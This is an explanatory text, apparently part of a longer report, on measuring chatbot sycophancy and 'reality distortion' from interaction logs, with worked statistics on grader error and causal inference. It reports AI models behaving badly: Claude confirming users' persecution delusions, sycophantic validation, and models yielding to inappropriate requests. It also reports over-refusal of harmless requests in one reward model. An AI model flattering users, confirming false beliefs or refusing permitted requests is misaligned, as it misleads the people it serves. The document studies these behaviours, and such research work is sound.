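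## What do interaction logs measure, and with how much error?

Trial participants know researchers are studying them, and even the largest trials of AI advice had only about 2,000 people. Interaction logs hold millions of conversations that people started for their own reasons, so they can reveal problems too rare to find in a trial. But researchers seldom read these conversations themselves. They usually publish a rate, and its meaning depends on which conversations they included, what they told an automatic grader to look for, and how often the grader was wrong.

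*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300. The study's instructions reserved this label for cases such as Claude confirming a delusion or presenting fabricated information as fact, with little or no objection from the user.

### How 1.5 million conversations become one rate

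| Step | What happens | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The researchers draw consumer chats at random from 12 to 19 December 2025 | 1,499,397 |
| Screening | A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, drops chats that look irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users | 110,233 remain |
| Grading | A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining chat from "none" to "severe" on several scales | About 1,140 show severe reality distortion potential |
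| Checking for harm | The larger model looks for signs of actual harm in chats with moderate or severe potential | About 720 show signs of distorted beliefs |

The screening step probably adds little error. On a separate set of 5,000 chats, the small model dropped 11.7% of those the larger model rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential harm. If it missed severe reality distortion at that rate, correcting for the misses would raise the figure from 0.076% to 0.086%. This test can't detect cases that both models miss, because it only compares one with the other.

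The choice of denominator matters more. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms studied. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which is more relevant to designing a sycophancy trial. Anthropic's later study of personal guidance reported sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations. The two figures are compatible because ordinary sycophancy can count as only "mild" on the scale Sharma and colleagues used, and the later study covered only people asking for guidance.

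The rate is also per conversation, not per person. If severe cases were spread at random, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one severe case that year. If a few people with persistent delusions account for most of the cases, almost everyone else faces a much lower risk. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

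The label depends on the user's behaviour as well as Claude's. The grader is instructed to treat a case as less serious if the user pushes back, so two identical replies can get different labels if only one of the users does so.

### Analysing chats without exposing them

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger at the company to read. Sharma and colleagues therefore used Clio, a system that lets analysts see patterns in conversations but not the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

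1. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

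Analysts then browse the surviving summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private data. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that private information can still leak.

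These protections limit what researchers can find. A new kind of harm that affects five people may never appear in the summaries, because Clio discards small groups. The rates reported by Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem because they come from labels on individual chats. But the researchers couldn't read ordinary conversations to check those labels. For their human check, they used chats that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the grader may make different mistakes on those than on ordinary ones.

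### Why the study measures potential harm

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows any of these. Suppose Claude tells a woman that her sister is "toxic" and drafts a message cutting off contact, and she replies "perfect, sending it". To tell whether the conversation harmed her, researchers would need to know how the sister had behaved, what the woman cares about, and whether she later regretted the message.

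They therefore measure the potential for harm. They compare this to the power of a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health, and so could mislead patients even if the doctor never does. In the chats, the most common source of reality distortion potential was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what other people think or feel. An assistant would fit both descriptions if it heard only a user's side of a quarrel with their sister and declared what the sister was thinking.

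Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot.

That would be right if the grader raised no false alarms. It checked for distorted beliefs only in the roughly 7,200 chats with moderate or severe potential, and flagged about 720. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200, half of the flagged cases would be mistakes. The researchers refined this part of the grader on only a handful of real examples, too few to rule out such an error rate. Some users may also have held their false beliefs before they opened the chat, and a log can't show what they would have believed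 without Claude.

### Who gives feedback?

Logs also contain people's reactions to the replies. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of potential and across topics. Conversations with signs of distorted beliefs also scored above average, which suggests that people hadn't noticed the distortion. Those with signs of regretted actions scored below average, but this result is partly circular because the grader identified them by looking for regret.

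The higher ratings are consistent with the experiments in which people preferred a sycophantic model, but they are weaker evidence. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply, and most users don't rate replies. Suppose 500 flattered users are pleased and 500 are unhappy. If 4% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 1% of the unhappy users click thumbs-down, the log will contain 20 positive ratings and 5 negative ones, an approval rate of 80%, even though only half of the users were pleased.

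Developers who trained models on such ratings might reward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into such replies. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from up to 32, didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The users who gave ratings apparently preferred such replies, but the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

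Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 messages from WildChat that users had sent after receiving a reply. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a manual check of 200 of the messages, about 86% of those without explicit feedback were new, unrelated requests. People may move on because the answer was what they needed or because they have given up on it.

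Liu and colleagues found far more feedback when they annotated every follow-up message in a smaller sample. In 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback, which includes a user asking for labels on a chart. A researcher could report almost any percentage of conversations with complaints by changing the definition of a complaint.

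Automatic detection adds error. On the fully annotated conversations, 61% of the messages GPT-4o-mini labelled as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A count based on its labels would be about 59% of the true number ($0.359/0.611$). On excerpts chosen because they ended in feedback, the same method's figures were 100% and 69%, respectively, so a detector's performance on clear examples is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary conversations.

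Even correctly identified feedback can be misleading about whether a model behaved well. Peng and colleagues found users complaining after a model had rightly refused a request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for giving in to inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage them to go further.

### Training on feedback anyway

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints can improve a model. They collected conversations in which a user had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to write a better reply, with or without seeing the complaint. They trained two small models on these replies. As a control, they also trained the models on GPT-4o-mini's replies to randomly chosen requests, which shows how much of any gain comes simply from learning from GPT-4o-mini.

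The results depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, hand-written problems, training on replies written with the complaint in view produced better models in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex, it produced worse models in all four. Training on randomly chosen conversations also beat training on those with complaints every time on WildBench, though two of the gaps were tiny. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

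Peng and colleagues argue for using heavily filtered user feedback. They discarded the ambiguous messages, kept about 186,000 cases, and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model to predict users' reactions. It scored 69.7% on a test of whether a model can ignore style and choose the correct answer. The best of eight established reward models, some of them much larger, scored 62.8%. On another standard benchmark, the new model scored below seven of the eight. Given the same amount of data, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users did better, which is an advantage of logs over a small team of paid raters.

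The training was surprisingly sensitive to a few bad labels. Peng and colleagues had corrected 572 cases in which users complained about a justified refusal, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained a smaller version of the model without this correction, its accuracy on requests that an assistant should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy on harmless requests that sound sensitive rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. So besides removing noise, the correction made the model more likely to refuse, even when the request was harmless.

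The filtering has a more basic flaw for a sycophancy protocol. Peng and colleagues treat an engaged follow-up question as positive feedback, but in conversations about personal advice, such a question is as doubtful a sign of benefit as continued use.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an automatic grader finds sycophancy in 9% of the old model's advice conversations and 7% of the new model's. Assume that it has a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning it flags 80% of the conversations that people would call sycophantic, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning it clears 95% of the others. If the true rate is $\theta$, the observed rate is the share of real cases it catches plus the share of false alarms:

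$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The old model's true rate is $(0.09 - 0.05)/0.75 = 5.3\%$, and the new model's is $(0.07-0.05)/0.75 = 2.7\%$. The observed rate fell by less than a quarter, but sycophancy fell by half. Counts per 1,000 conversations show why:

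| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic conversations | 53 | 27 |
| Sycophantic and flagged | 43 | 21 |
| Not sycophantic but flagged | 47 | 49 |
| All flagged | 90 | 70 |

False alarms stayed almost constant, which made the improvement look smaller than it was. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and shows that an imperfect grader generally overstates low rates and understates high ones.

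The corrected rates are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. The estimated fall in sycophancy would be two-thirds with a specificity of 0.94, but 40% with a specificity of 0.96. The gap between the models is more stable, at 2.6 to 2.7 percentage points in all three cases, because an error in specificity shifts both rates by a similar amount. A developer could be fairly confident in reporting a fall of 2.7 percentage points, but much less confident in reporting that sycophancy had halved.

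Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's labels with people's labels on a sample of conversations. If people labelled 100 sycophantic conversations and 100 others, the formula that Lee and colleagues use would give a margin of error of about 5.4 points on the old model's 5.3%, even with unlimited machine labels. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 conversations without sycophancy, because a small error in specificity affects so many cases. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a few of each kind first, then concentrating on whichever adds more uncertainty. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,100 conversations without sycophancy and 500 with it.

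*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the grader is barely better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by ten.

Reusing the grader's error rates for both models is valid only if it judges both equally well. Training against sycophancy might teach a model to flatter more subtly rather than less often. If the new model were as sycophantic as the old one but the grader detected only 43% of its flattery, the observed rate would fall from 9% to 7%. Developers therefore need human labels for conversations with each model.

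### When most alarms are false

With rare harms, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose a million conversations include 769 harmful ones, or 1 in 1,300, and a grader catches 80% of them:

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 615 | 49,962 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 615 | 9,992 | 5.8% |
| 99.9% | 615 | 999 | 38% |
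| 99.99% | 615 | 100 | 86% |

A specificity of 95% would be respectable for measuring common sycophancy but useless for measuring severe reality distortion potential, which is rare. Screening helps because the main grader can't raise false alarms about conversations that have been screened out. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the main grader assessed 110,233 conversations and labeled about 1,140 as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly gave that label to 1% of the conversations it assessed, about 1,100 of the 1,140 would be false alarms.

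The human check was too small to exclude this. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the grader gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but that measure counts rating a moderate case "severe" as agreement, even though such errors would inflate the headline rate. Even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the grader had raised no false alarms, the rule of three would only have ruled out false-alarm rates above about 6%.

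Some of the severe cases are very probably real. The summaries describe Claude telling users that intelligence agencies were persecuting them, in words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". But the true rate could be well below 1 in 1,300, or above it if the grader missed many cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. Their narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for signs of distorted beliefs, account for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes.

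### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct machine labels. Researchers have a machine grader label every conversation and people label a random sample. They then use the sample to estimate how far off the grader's rate is.

Say the grader flags 9.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 others, people find sycophancy in 5.6%, while the grader flags 9.5%. The grader was 3.9 points too high in the sample, so the estimate is $9.0 - 3.9 = 5.1\%$. The general formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

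$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{large}} + \big(\bar Z_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the rate according to the grader, $\bar Z$ is the rate according to people, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the machine labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the grader is biased, because errors in the two $\bar g$ terms cancel on average. In every example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by contrast, intervals computed from uncorrected machine labels missed the true value.

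Machine labels don't always improve precision. For a true rate of 5.3% and the grader assumed above, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited machine labels would give these results:

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 |
| Correction using sensitivity and specificity | ±1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight ($\lambda = 0.46$) | ±1.1 |

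Two of the three ways of using the machine labels are worse than ignoring them, because this grader raises so many false alarms. With the best weight, about 650 human labels would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than one might expect from 100,000 machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of human labels, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the machine labels carry no information.

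The older correction can still be the better choice if the labelled conversations aren't a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can then be biased, while the older correction stays accurate as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on labelled and unlabelled conversations. The labelled conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study would be a problem for either method. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, which would distort simple prediction-powered inference. The conversations also came from users who gave ratings, and the grader may not be equally accurate on other users' conversations.

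When a harm is rare, reading a simple random sample wastes most of the human effort. If 1 in 1,300 conversations contains a severe case, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Researchers can get a better estimate by having people read many of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, then weighting each group by its size. But the unflagged group is so large that even a low miss rate matters. If the grader missed one case in every 10,000 unflagged conversations, a log of 1.5 million would contain about 150 missed cases. To rule out a miss rate that high, people would have to label about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful case.

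### Human labels can miss the outcome too

All these corrections estimate the rate we would get if people labelled every conversation. They can't show whether those labels are related to what happens to users afterwards. A study of school lessons was able to examine a similar link because it had both expert ratings and a measure of pupils' learning.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of US mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. The models rated aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The data also included each teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much their pupils' test results improved over the year compared with what the pupils' earlier results and background would predict.

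Hardy and Kim compared lessons in pairs. When a model rated lesson A above lesson B, they checked whether the experts agreed and whether the pupils of lesson A's teacher learned more. They summarized the results with Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a $\tau$ of 0.1 means agreement on 55 pairs out of 100.

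The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at identifying the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned more, and in many cases their ratings were negatively related to learning. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so switching to another model would probably not have fixed the problem.

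Combining models didn't help either. Hardy and Kim tried keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed and, separately, giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. Both methods often made the ratings' relationship with learning worse. Agreement between graders is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of conversations and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, all three could be wrong together up to 20% of the time. If a second Claude model agreed with the first about reality distortion, that would therefore add little evidence that either was right.

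The study doesn't show that the models were useless. A year of test results is a noisy measure of a short stretch of one lesson, and the models had only a transcript while the experts had seen the video. In earlier research, even expert ratings averaged over many observations correlated with learning at only 0.09 or 0.18, depending on the rating scheme, so a strong relationship was unlikely for the models. The negative relationships and the failure of consensus are harder to explain by noise alone, though they come from one dataset about one school subject.

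The expert correlations also suggest that a sycophancy grader could match trained raters perfectly and still miss the conversations that leave people less willing to apologize. Researchers could test this by running the grader on transcripts from a trial that randomly varied the AI's sycophancy and followed up with people afterward, then checking whether participants in the group with fewer flagged conversations repaired more quarrels.

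## When the logs improve after a change, did the change cause it?

A company can accurately measure a clear fall in sycophancy after releasing a new model and still not know whether its protocol caused the fall. Anthropic's study of personal guidance is a good example, because Anthropic used its logs to find a problem, trained a model to fix it and then measured an improvement.

The sycophancy rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the 37,657 guidance conversations, and 9% across all of them. Spirituality had a higher rate (38%), but relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

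It then looked for an explanation. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback had the same effect on every topic, six extra percentage points would add only about half a point of sycophancy ($0.06 \times 9$), while the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Something else about relationship conversations must explain most of the gap, perhaps that Claude hears only one side.

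### The stress test

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, on the synthetic relationship scenarios described earlier, then tested both models in three steps:

1. Find real guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic.
2. Give the new model part of the conversation, including the earlier model's replies, as if it had written those replies itself. This is called prefilling.
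3. Let the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply for sycophancy.

This test measures how well a model recovers after a conversation has gone wrong, which is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have apparently already said. Opus 4.7's rate on relationship guidance halved in this test, which doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%.

A model can behave well in a new conversation but fail to correct course in an existing one. In an earlier post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported a similar test on a broad set of old conversations that were not selected for failure. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in new simulated conversations, all three scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic thinks Haiku corrected course more often because its training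 had emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive.

### Other explanations for an improvement

Anthropic doesn't credit its new training data with the halving, since "without a counterfactual we can't make causal claims". But the stress test does exclude some explanations that would trouble a comparison of ordinary conversations before and after a release:

| Possible explanation | Ordinary conversations, before and after | Stress test |
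|---|---|---|
| Other changes in the model | Possible | Possible |
| Different users | Possible | Excluded, because both models continue the same conversations |
| Different topics | Possible | Excluded for the same reason |
| Users reacting to the new model | Possible | Excluded, because no user replies |
| Regression to the mean | Possible if the company acted after an unusually bad month | Possible, because the conversations were past failures |
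| A changed grader | Possible | Excluded if one grader scores both models |

Sycophancy fell across personal guidance as a whole, not just in relationship guidance, and Anthropic describes this as the training generalizing. That may be right, but an unrelated change that made the model more candid about everything would produce the same pattern. If only relationship guidance had improved, the targeted training would be a more convincing explanation.

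In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers studied the political judgements of five chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. Partway through, Mistral moved its chatbot to a new version. The chatbot's average "action score" fell from 3.20 in the 14 days before the switch to 2.50 in the 16 days after, and its judgements became more cautious. The switch is a very likely cause, because neither users nor topics could have changed, and a fault in the researchers' procedure would probably have affected the other four chatbots too. But Mistral didn't state which model was behind the new version, so the study can't show whether a new model, new instructions or something else made the difference.

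Randomly assigning users to two models doesn't reveal which change caused an improvement if the models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways. In a later addendum, OpenAI says its work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The accompanying safety evaluations compare the 15 August and 3 October versions of the model. Versions seven weeks apart probably differ in fewer ways than two model generations do, but comparing them still doesn't isolate the effect of one change.

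### When the mix of conversations changes

Changes in topic can lower the overall rate even if the model stays the same. From Anthropic's figures, the rate outside relationships must be about $(9 - 0.12 \times 25)/0.88 = 6.8\%$. If relationships fell from 12% to 6% of guidance conversations and nothing else changed, the overall rate would be

$$0.06 \times 25\% + 0.94 \times 6.8\% \approx 7.9\%.$$

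If the mix of topics stayed the same and the model became sycophantic half as often on relationship questions, the overall rate would be 7.5%. A company that tracked only the overall rate could hardly tell this improvement from a seasonal dip in relationship questions.

Researchers can correct for this by stratifying: they calculate the rate for each topic, then combine the rates using the same topic shares for both periods. In the first example, the adjusted rate would correctly stay at 9%. This works if the conversations within each topic are comparable between the two periods. If people ask less about break-ups and more about dating profiles, the relationship rate could fall for that reason alone, and researchers would need finer categories.

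The mix of users can also change. Suppose a tenth of the people asking about relationships want someone to take their side, and the model flatters them 70% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. The overall rate is 25%. If a new model is less warm and that tenth moves to another chatbot, the rate falls to 20%, even if the new model flatters each group as often as the old one did. The people who left may now be getting worse advice elsewhere, which the logs don't show.

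Researchers shouldn't correct for every difference between two periods, because the new model may have caused some of them. For example, a candid model may provoke more pushback, and pushback is associated with more sycophancy. Comparing only conversations without pushback would therefore remove part of the new model's effect. It is safer to stratify by things the model couldn't have influenced, such as the topic of the user's first message, but even that is safe only if the release didn't change who uses the product or what they ask about.

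### Conversations chosen because they went badly

A model's replies vary by chance, so some of its failures are bad luck. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being sycophantic in 90% of conversations and a 54% chance in the other 10%. Its overall rate is 9%. If researchers collect the conversations where it failed and run the same model on them again, it will fail in only

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.04^2 + 0.1 \times 0.54^2}{0.09} = 34\%$$

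of them, where $p$ is the chance of failure in a given conversation. The rate has dropped from 100% to 34% with no change in the model. This is regression to the mean: cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time.

Anthropic avoided the simplest form of this mistake by comparing Opus 4.7's new replies with new replies from Opus 4.6, rather than with the original failures. But the choice of conversations could still favour the new model. Suppose all the original failures came from Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 is just as sycophantic overall but has unrelated weaknesses. With the numbers in the example above, Opus 4.6 would fail in 34% of the selected conversations and Opus 4.7 in 9%, because the conversations were selected for Opus 4.6's failures.

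This bias is smaller if the models tend to fail in the same conversations, as successive models from one company probably do to some extent. It also matters less if most of the failures came from models older than Opus 4.6. Researchers can avoid it by choosing conversations without looking at how any model did, though many of those will be easy. Or they can choose conversations in which a third model failed, provided that model is equally related to both models being compared.

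Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for improvements in Anthropic's ordinary logs. The 25% rate for relationships came from about 4,500 conversations, so its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Chance variation in the original sample couldn't explain a fall by half.

### Comparing the change with a change elsewhere

If a company releases a model in some countries first, researchers can use the others to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose sycophancy falls from 9% to 6% where the new model is available and from 9.5% to 8.5% where it isn't. Something other than the release, such as a change in season, apparently accounts for one point of the fall. The difference-in-differences estimate is

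$$(6 - 9) - (8.5 - 9.5) = -2 \text{ points}.$$

With many groups and periods, researchers usually fit a regression,

$$y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \gamma_t + \delta D_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt},$$

where $y_{gt}$ is the rate in group $g$ at time $t$, $\alpha_g$ allows for lasting differences between groups, $\gamma_t$ for events that affect everyone, and $D_{gt}$ is 1 once a group has the new model. The effect is $\delta$. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses a regression of this kind to compare online communities that a chatbot could replace with ones it couldn't.

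The method assumes that the groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the release, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so researchers can check only whether the rates moved in parallel before it.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), by Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, used a staggered release in this way. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the countries. Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, or 49%. In a separate comparison, independent raters judged petitions from users with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

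But the petitions didn't do better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). Grading only the text would have made the tool look like a success. A sycophancy protocol could fail in the same way if it improved Claude's replies but not, for example, a user's relationship with their sister.

Corpus and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. Petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed similar trends before the release. The number of people writing petitions stayed close to a forecast based on earlier data, so there was no sign that the tool had attracted many weaker writers. The researchers also examined 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. Second petitions tended to do worse than first ones even among people who never had the tool, which the researchers attributed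 to regression to the mean. Among people who gained access between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Without the other groups of repeat writers for comparison, the researchers could have wrongly attributed the whole drop to the tool.

The main weakness is the use of a single comparison country, Australia. It held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the 11-week period, and national events like this can affect a country's petitions for reasons unrelated to AI. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they added New Zealand and India, which makes this less worrying. A company could avoid the problem by choosing at random which of many regions get a model first, which would make a staggered release a randomized trial with regions as the units.

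When a release reaches everyone at once, researchers have to find a comparison group some other way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether new Claude models made programmers at one company more productive by comparing those who used AI with those who didn't in the same month. It also ran a placebo test using August 2025, when no model came out, as a fake release date. An effect at that date would have suggested that AI users were already pulling ahead for other reasons. None of the three real releases had a significant effect, but the comparison couldn't detect benefits that also reached non-users, for example through code their colleagues had written with AI.

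Anthropic could similarly compare conversations about relationships with conversations about other topics. But if training on relationship scenarios also makes Claude more candid about careers, subtracting the improvement on careers would remove part of the effect Anthropic wants to measure.

### Weighting people

Sometimes people choose for themselves which version to use, as with the optional "candid mode" imagined earlier. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to people who made an unusual choice for someone like them:

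$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{T_i Y_i}{e(x_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,Y_i}{1-e(x_i)}\right).$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if person $i$ used candid mode, $Y_i$ is their outcome, and $e(x_i)$, the propensity, is the probability that someone with characteristics $x_i$ would choose candid mode.

Suppose half of 1,000 users are self-critical, and 80% of them choose candid mode, compared with 20% of the others. Without candid mode, self-critical people score 5 for willingness to apologize and the others score 3. Candid mode adds half a point for everyone. The raw averages are 5.1 with candid mode and 3.4 without it, a difference of 1.7. With weighting, each self-critical person in candid mode counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ people, and each of the others in candid mode counts as $1/0.2 = 5$. The averages become 4.5 and 4.0, a difference of 0.5, which is the true effect.

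Adjusting for $x$ works only if $x$ includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of choosing either version. Logs rarely record how self-critical someone is, and leaving it out brings the bias back.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data have the same weakness. When people write their own prompts and then rate the answers, the same trait can influence both the prompts and the ratings. Medical experts ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their ratings might learn that everyone who asks such questions wants jargon. Similarly, people who want comfort may write one-sided accounts of a quarrel and then reward an assistant for taking their side. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break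 the link between raters' traits and the prompts.

### Weighting replies

Developers can also weight the replies in old logs to estimate how a new model would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. If $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ is the old model's probability of giving reply $a$ in conversation $x$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)$ is the new model's, then

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\,Y_i.$$

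Suppose the old model asks about the other person's view in 20% of conversations about quarrels, and users score 5 for willingness to apologize when it asks and 4 when it doesn't, for an average of 4.2. If the new model would ask in 60% of these conversations, we can estimate its average before anyone talks to it by reweighting the old model's logs. The conversations where the old model asked get a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and the rest get $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The estimate is $0.2 \times 3 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4.6$.

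Hidden traits are less of a problem here than when people choose a version. A model picks its reply using only the text it receives and some randomness, so a log that keeps all of that text contains everything that influenced the choice. The difficulty is that real replies aren't a choice between two options. They are long strings of tokens (words or parts of words), and the ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model is just 5% more likely to produce each token, a reply of 200 tokens gets a weight of

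$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000.$$

In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel out. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the share of the data that remains useful after weighting is about $e^{-Ts^2}$ for a reply of $T$ tokens. For 200-token replies, 61% remains useful if $s = 0.05$. If $s = 0.2$, only 0.03% does, so 100,000 conversations would carry about as much information as 34. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length.

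Measurements on real models are also discouraging. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between a model's answers to mathematics problems before and after feedback averaged only 0.13 per token, but 142 for whole answers, which corresponds to a weight with 62 digits.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used the effective sample size, $(\sum W_i)^2/\sum W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is the weight of each reply, to measure how much information remained after reweighting. When they reweighted one Llama model's replies to evaluate the same model with a different system prompt, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the data, or about 30 replies. For an identical copy of the model, it should have been about 100% but was 26%, probably because the software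 calculated the probabilities unreliably.

Reweighting the logs ranked only 38% of model pairs correctly, worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% but accuracy only to 47%, because the old model rarely wrote the kinds of replies the new ones would. Generating fresh replies and scoring them with a calibrated automatic grader ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The correct order was based on GPT-5's scores rather than people's, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

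Fresh replies are therefore much better for estimating how often a new model flatters. They can't fully replace weighting, because nobody has acted on them. An old log with a follow-up survey shows whether people apologized after the old model's replies, while a grader can only guess what they would have done after new ones.

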